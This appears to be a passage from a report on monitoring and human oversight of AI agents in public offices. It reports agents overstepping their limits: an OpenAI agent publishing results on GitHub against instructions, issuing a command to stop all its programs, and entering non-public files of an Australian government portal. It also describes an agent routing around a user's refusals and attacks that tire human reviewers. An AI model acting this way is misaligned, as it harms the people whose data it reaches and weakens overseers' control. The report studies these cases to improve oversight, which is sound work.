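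| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 0.79 | €6.17 | €6.96 | €10.13 |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 1.19 | €4.68 | €5.87 | €10.61 |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 1.40 | €3.98 | €5.38 | €10.97 |
| No agent | 5.53 | 0 (assumed) | €11.06 | €11.06 | €11.06 |

The loosest limit is the cheapest if an error costs €1, and the strictest is the cheapest if an error costs €5. Above about €6.20, having people make every decision would cost less than using the agent with any of these limits. The savings therefore depend on the cost of an error, which few offices know. For the permit agent, it would have to include the cost to a resident who builds a garage and then has to tear it down.

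The simulated agent was a table of past frequencies, so its error rates don't predict those of a modern language model, which might do much better or fail in other ways. The calculation also leaves out the fixed costs of monitoring, such as maintaining the register and the rules. The link between autonomy and oversight still applies to real agents, since a looser limit saves staff time but lets through more errors that only later monitoring can find.

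A reviewer might be most useful in the 33 situations released to the agent when the limit rose from 1.5 to 2 bits. They made up only 13.4 per cent of decisions in the test cases, but 69.1 per cent of the cases passed through at least one of them. A person checking only those situations would therefore see most cases at least once.

### An agent that OpenAI paused

Both of these studies used simulations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a July 2026 post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes monitoring in actual use. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Staff then saw unwanted behaviour that the tests before launch had missed. One agent was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it also published them on GitHub. In other cases, every step could look acceptable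 while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, which is the problem that rules about whole sequences are meant to solve.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the agent's entire sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue. After testing these changes, the company restored limited access.

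In this case, OpenAI had records, automatic alerts, the authority to stop the agent and a route back into the approval, which are nearly all the parts described above. The company quickly withdrew what the agent had published but could not fully undo the effects, because other people had already seen it, and six later record entries in the same public competition cite it.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It gives no counts, and it judged the severity itself. One of those judgements is debatable, because the agent had issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

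In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi objects more generally that a company that keeps fixing problems one at a time is "sitting on a time bomb", because it may leave the underlying cause in place. The risk is greatest when the company trains the model on the same failures it later uses as tests, because a good score may then show only that the model has learned to avoid those examples. The town could reduce this risk by using some of the faulty cases it finds only to test the agent, not to change it.

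### An agent in an Australian government portal

The second case went much worse. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

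Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the access. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, five days after the email was sent and 88 days after the access.

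OpenAI must have kept detailed records, because it could reconstruct the agent's actions weeks later. But none of the published accounts mentions an alert in June, and the company found the access only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Apparently no rule or person noticed the problem in time to stop the agent.

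The July post described monitoring of internal use, which probably did not cover all training and evaluation. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, a summary of the changes the company announced in the summer, OpenAI then improved its log collection, extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to long sessions and training runs, and added a system that escalates concerns in several stages. These changes suggest where its monitoring had been weak in June.

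The four-week gap between the record and the email was not caused by a failure of detection. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now thinks it should have informed those affected sooner. The email of 10 September still reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (login details or keys), but the company's public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. Both accounts presumably drew on the same records, so complete logs did not prevent a wrong or at least premature conclusion.

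Services Australia did not notice the access either, although its cybersecurity centre works around the clock. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the access might not have come to light without the email. In June 2024, an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had found that the agency had only partly implemented effective responses to security incidents. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since released 18 recommendations but not the findings of its review, so there is still no official public explanation of why the systems missed it.

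A public body's own register and approvals cannot cover a case like this. Services Australia never approved this agent and could not have listed it, so it depended on its own security monitoring and on the company telling it promptly. One of the recommendations, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this more firmly, as a plan to create a regulator and require companies to report hacks. A deadline would have shortened the second delay but not the first 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed the incident.

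### What has anyone measured?

To judge whether monitoring works, an organisation would want to know how many incidents it catches, how many false alarms it raises, how long detection takes and how many staff hours it needs. OpenAI's July post gives no figures for any of these. The company says there that the first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions, so there were false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how many there were for each real problem. *Agent Behavior Mining* measured opinions, and *The Stochastic Gap* used a simulation to count referrals to people but did not test whether monitoring detects anything.

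The Australian case is a single example of slow detection. It is probably weak evidence about typical performance, because incidents that monitors stop within minutes rarely lead to a parliamentary inquiry. Monitoring did better in Voroshilov's simulated asset manager, where the check before sending stopped every email to an ineligible person, but that rule was simple enough to program exactly.

The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, Information Age reports. That figure is for a search after the event at one of the largest AI companies. The permit agent's logs would be tiny in comparison. At 10 kilobytes per action, 4,800 actions a day would fill about 12 gigabytes in a working year, which an ordinary laptop can store. The town's main expense would be the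 time people spend reading the logs.

The town could test how well its monitoring works fairly cheaply by planting faults. Staff would add 50 invented faulty cases over a few months without telling the people on duty, then record how many those people caught and how quickly. If they caught 45, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 78 to 97 per cent. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought of planting, but it would still be better evidence than a questionnaire.

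### The logs are a privacy risk of their own

A complete log of an agent's work also records personal information about the people it deals with. The permit agent's log would contain residents' letters, their finances if they ask for a refund, and any illness a neighbour mentions in an objection. *Agent Behavior Mining* includes a short sample log, and even that contains a customer's first name and order. It recommends policies to limit the personal data in such logs but doesn't test any.

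Keeping a second copy of sensitive data creates another place it can leak from. Services Australia recorded 6,042 privacy incidents in the three years to mid-2025, according to an ANAO audit. Those incidents did not come from agent logs, but they show how often privacy incidents occur at an agency that handles a large population's data.

Staff also have reason to object to continuous monitoring, because the log would show how long each clerk took to confirm a letter, how often she overruled the agent and what she typed into it. A manager could use this to rate her, even if the town collected it to supervise the software. In Germany, works councils have a legal say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a private company there could not switch on such a log without involving its works council. Clerks who feel watched may also stop reporting the agent's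 mistakes, or use a private chatbot that their employer does not log, as some British council staff have already done.

The objection is strong against a log that keeps everything indefinitely and is open to everyone. The town could record a file's number without copying its contents, replace clerks' names with codes, and ban using the log for staff appraisals. Kaptein and colleagues' two levels of access would also help, since only people investigating an incident could see the contents.

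Each of these protections makes monitoring somewhat worse. A monitor that sees only file numbers cannot detect that a letter repeats a neighbour's diagnosis, and one that follows a whole sequence of actions needs access to what the agent read. Deleting logs early can also destroy evidence before anyone looks for it. OpenAI discovered the June access up to 54 days later, by which time a 30-day deletion rule could have erased the traces. The town could reasonably keep the bare record of actions for six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, and delete most of the contents much sooner, though it would then be unable to explain some old mistakes.

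## Can the staff who work with agents also oversee them?

An organisation that monitors its agents has to decide who reads the records and who can stop an agent. Schmitz and colleagues favour distributed oversight, in which the departments that use agents do most of the daily supervision. In the town hall, the clerks who used to write the letters about garages would supervise the agent that now writes them.

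### The case for moving oversight into departments

Schmitz and colleagues argue that supervising an agent takes knowledge of the subject, and that consulting an outside unit about every question costs too much. They also offer three design principles for the software that people use to oversee agents:

- **Separate users.** Either technical staff or subject specialists should be able to use a tool without the other group. Existing tools often mix technical measurements with information about individual cases, although public bodies usually give these tasks to different people.
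- **Screens designed with the staff.** Where non-technical officials supervise an agent live, they should help design the controls, which should use the terms of their own work. A permit clerk might read "this zoning plan is out of date" where a technician would see an error code.
- **Allowance for old systems.** Many public services still run partly on paper or on old software, so a tool cannot assume that it records the whole process. A person must be able to take over when the automatic checks cannot follow a case.

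The researchers did not build or test such a tool. Their proposal would also add work for staff whom the interviewed officials described as overloaded and weak in digital skills. Clearer screens might make up for some of the missing skills, but none of the principles would give staff more time, so the proposal depends on how well people supervise agents when they are busy. Most of the evidence on this comes from programmers, who have used agents longest.

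### What programmers understand about the permissions they give

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who work in software respond when an agent asks for permission, for example to change a file or run a command. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 practitioners, half in Sweden and 13 in large companies. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission answered the questions about it.

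Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. The survey respondents were more confident, and 73 per cent claimed full understanding. But 63 per cent of respondents doubted that agents always do what they claim to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 held both views. The interviews may explain this, because participants felt they understood what they could see, such as changed files and results, but were less sure how the agent chose its steps or used their data. One had approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected.

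Of the 107 respondents, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve them by default (they could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", said one interviewee. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the requests and only tested the result. Participants became more careful when a request was unexpected or involved writing or deleting, which 77 per cent said they check more closely.

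Many practitioners relied less on single approvals than on other kinds of supervision:

| What respondents do | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits in advance | 50% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review the changes step by step | 31% |

One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Similarly, if a clerk refused to let the permit agent open a neighbour's objection, the agent might find the same details in a summary elsewhere. Using software to block the agent's access to all such data would be safer than relying on the clerk to refuse each request.

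Salerno and colleagues did not test respondents' understanding, so the 73 per cent figure measures confidence. Respondents probably overstated their attention too, because 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions but only 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully. Recruitment through personal contacts, Reddit and social media may also have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

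### Are caseworkers in a better position?

Some of these findings probably apply to caseworkers, since they would also see the same harmless request many times and have deadlines.

Caseworkers have an advantage over programmers in approving an agent's work, because a permit clerk approves a letter in ordinary language on a subject she knows, while a programmer may have to approve a line of code whose effects are hard to predict. This only helps if the screen shows the letter and the facts behind it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval prevented damage.

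In other ways caseworkers are worse off than programmers. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, try an agent in an isolated environment and run automatic tests. A letter that a resident has acted on is much harder to take back. Programmers also often choose their own tools and limits, while caseworkers have to work with what their employer bought.

The programmers' judgements about risk may not suit public offices either. Nearly all survey respondents (98 per cent) were more willing to let an agent read things than to let it change them. In a benefits office, however, an agent may do harm just by reading the wrong file. Most respondents also said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but a benefits office could follow that rule only by not using agents for its main work.

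### How often people approve what they should refuse

Experiments can measure what people only self-report in surveys. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who resemble caseworkers more than programmers do. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

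One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average number of requests | Average time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
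| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Approve flagged actions | 44 | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Set rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including the rules | 40% |

Even the people who saw every action let through 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The group with rules did clearly worse than the group that had to approve every action. Members of the group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. Yan could not establish why they approved more.

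The danger is somewhat smaller than the results suggest, because an unrequested action isn't always unwelcome. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The day was also simulated, so nobody lost money or privacy. But the result matters for a bounded approval, because a rule that "a clerk must confirm" works like Yan's "ask" and limits the agent only as far as the clerk is willing to say no.

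Participants in Yan's experiment could see what each action was. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find a hidden mistake, which is harder. Thirty-six people each used an agent to write six short programs. Two of the six contained a fault that the automatic checks missed, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the balance was not zero.

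Participants found and repaired the fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. They made some additional check in 65 attempts, but in many cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases their test exposed the fault but they misread the result. Of the 43 failed attempts, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners repaired 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results support the argument that the overseer should know the subject. That knowledge was not enough on its own, because the advanced programmers still failed to repair more than two in five faults.

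People who repaired the fault spent almost 11 minutes on the task, compared with six for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference is not proof that slower checking finds more faults. Eye-movement and heart-rate sensors could not reliably distinguish the two groups, which suggests that an employer couldn't use them to tell whether a clerk is really checking.

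A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so this result is tentative. The tasks were also artificial, and the share of people who found the fault ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks.

### Every action, exceptions or samples

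If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two control programs for the same coding agent. One refers five actions a day to a person and the other refers 500. The second has the worse outcome because the person tires and starts approving everything. Yan's experiment doesn't contradict this, since 18 requests in a few minutes are too few to tire anyone.

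Attackers can also target reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

An example with invented detection rates shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the permit agent writes 400 letters a day, four of them faulty. A clerk who takes five minutes over each letter spots 80 per cent of the faulty ones, and a clerk who takes one minute spots 30 per cent. The automatic rule from the earlier monitoring example flags 90 per cent of faulty letters and 5 per cent of sound ones.

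| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Faulty letters stopped before sending |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads every letter carefully | 33 hours | 3.2 |
| A clerk reads every letter quickly | 6.7 hours | 1.2 |
| A clerk carefully reads the letters that the rule flags | 2 hours | 2.9 |
| A clerk carefully reads 20 random letters after sending | 1.7 hours | 0 |

Reading only the flagged letters works better than reading every letter quickly if the rule catches more than about 38 per cent of the faults. It might catch a far smaller share of misstatements of the law. Reading a sample would reveal some of those it misses, but would find only about one faulty letter every six days, too late to stop it. Reading both the flagged letters and the sample takes less than four hours a day.

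The town's bounded approval also requires a clerk to confirm every letter that could lead a resident to start building. If a quarter of the letters are of this kind, reading them properly would take more than eight hours a day, which is a full-time job. The town would save less than it hoped, but it would know the cost of the checking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects to any arrangement that relies on finished work. According to the paper, agents make errors that do not show in their output, so people have to judge the process while it is running. For example, a letter may give the right answer even though the agent read a file it should not have opened. The Singapore document lists ways to involve people earlier, such as approving the agent's plan before it starts, correcting a proposed action, or redirecting the agent during a task. It also cites measurements by Anthropic,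 which makes the model Claude, suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This fits what the programmers told Salerno and colleagues.

### What a person needs in order to step in

Interrupting an agent is hard if the only choices are to let it run or switch it off. The researcher Thomas Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for a system's support for exceptional and temporary changes by its users. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of the emergency braking assistant in trucks. It sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers turn it off and then forget to turn it on again. A better button would suspend the assistant for a set time, after which it would resume by itself and tell the driver.

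While the surveying office corrects an error in the land register, the clerk could similarly hold back all letters about one street and let the agent continue with the rest of the town. She would need several things to do this.

She needs to know what the agent is doing, which source it used and what her intervention will change. Everyone affected must be able to see when the intervention begins and ends, or the heritage office may wonder why its cases have stopped. The controls must be quick to reach, and she must be able to undo her mistakes.

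The clerk also needs authority. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision. Management must therefore decide who may intervene and under what conditions. If a supervisor asks about the backlog every time a clerk stops a letter, the clerk will soon learn not to stop them.

Practice matters because some interventions are harder than others. Herrmann ranks them in six levels of mental effort. Rejecting one letter is easy, but changing a threshold that affects several connected cases requires a clerk to predict the consequences. Staff can also practise by deciding a case before they see the agent's proposal. This loses most of the time the agent would save on that case, so an office would probably do it for only a few. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of hidden faults repaired rose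 from 28 to 51 per cent in the second round, after participants had seen their earlier results. The feedback may have helped, although participants had also had more time to get used to the tasks. Clerks could get the same kind of feedback from faults planted to test the monitoring.

Time is the easiest condition for organisations to neglect. Herrmann expects people to intervene occasionally rather than watch every detail, and thinks an office should change the system itself if staff keep making the same correction. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) adds that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Staff told to read all 400 letters carefully would probably end up skimming them.

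These requirements are plausible but untested. Herrmann says that they do not come from empirical studies and that no complete system of this kind exists yet. The six levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions.

### Who answers for a letter that a clerk approved?

If one clerk had to confirm all 400 letters in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. If one of the letters told a resident that he needed no permit for his garage, and the town later ordered him to tear it down, the log would show the clerk's name next to that letter.

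There is a case for holding an employee responsible for an agent's action that she confirmed. She could have refused, she knows the rules, and people have less reason to take confirmations seriously if nobody answers for them. Schmitz and colleagues want oversight screens that staff can understand, partly so that the organisation can attribute an agent's actions to a person.

But an understandable screen is not enough to make it fair to hold the clerk responsible. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility, because people may keep the formal duty without the understanding they need to carry it out. Their participants were mostly confident when they missed a fault, so they had no warning to look again. The clerk also did not choose how many letters to review. A manager who assigns 400 a day can predict that some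 faults will get through, even if he can't say which.

It seems fairest to judge the clerk by what a careful colleague would have noticed with the same screen and the same 72 seconds. The town could test this by mixing the letter in with others and giving them to several experienced clerks. If most of them also approved it, the fault lies with the arrangement and the manager who set it up. If they all saw at once that the letter named the wrong street, the clerk should explain why she missed it. She should also explain why she approved any letters without opening them, but the office should first ask whether she had time to open them.

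### What a central unit still has to do

A department with a long backlog is poorly suited to decide how much checking is enough, because each extra minute spent checking a letter delays its own work. A central unit should therefore set the maximum number of confirmations per person and be able to stop an agent even if the department objects.

The unit should also review some of the cases itself, because Schmitz and colleagues are concerned that an agent may influence its supervisors. A clerk who has read thousands of the agent's letters may no longer notice that it always interprets an ambiguous rule against the applicant, but a reviewer from outside the department might. The unit would have to borrow someone who knows building law, perhaps from a neighbouring town, since its own staff would be no better at spotting a zoning error than a security officer.

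The central unit has to watch for combinations of data from several offices and tell all of them when a model or shared tool changes. It can also collect clerks' corrections. If three departments keep correcting the same mistake, the agent needs changing, but a single department might see only a few odd cases.

Small towns could share such a unit, as several public authorities can already share a data protection officer. The clerks would still need time during their working day to read the letters.
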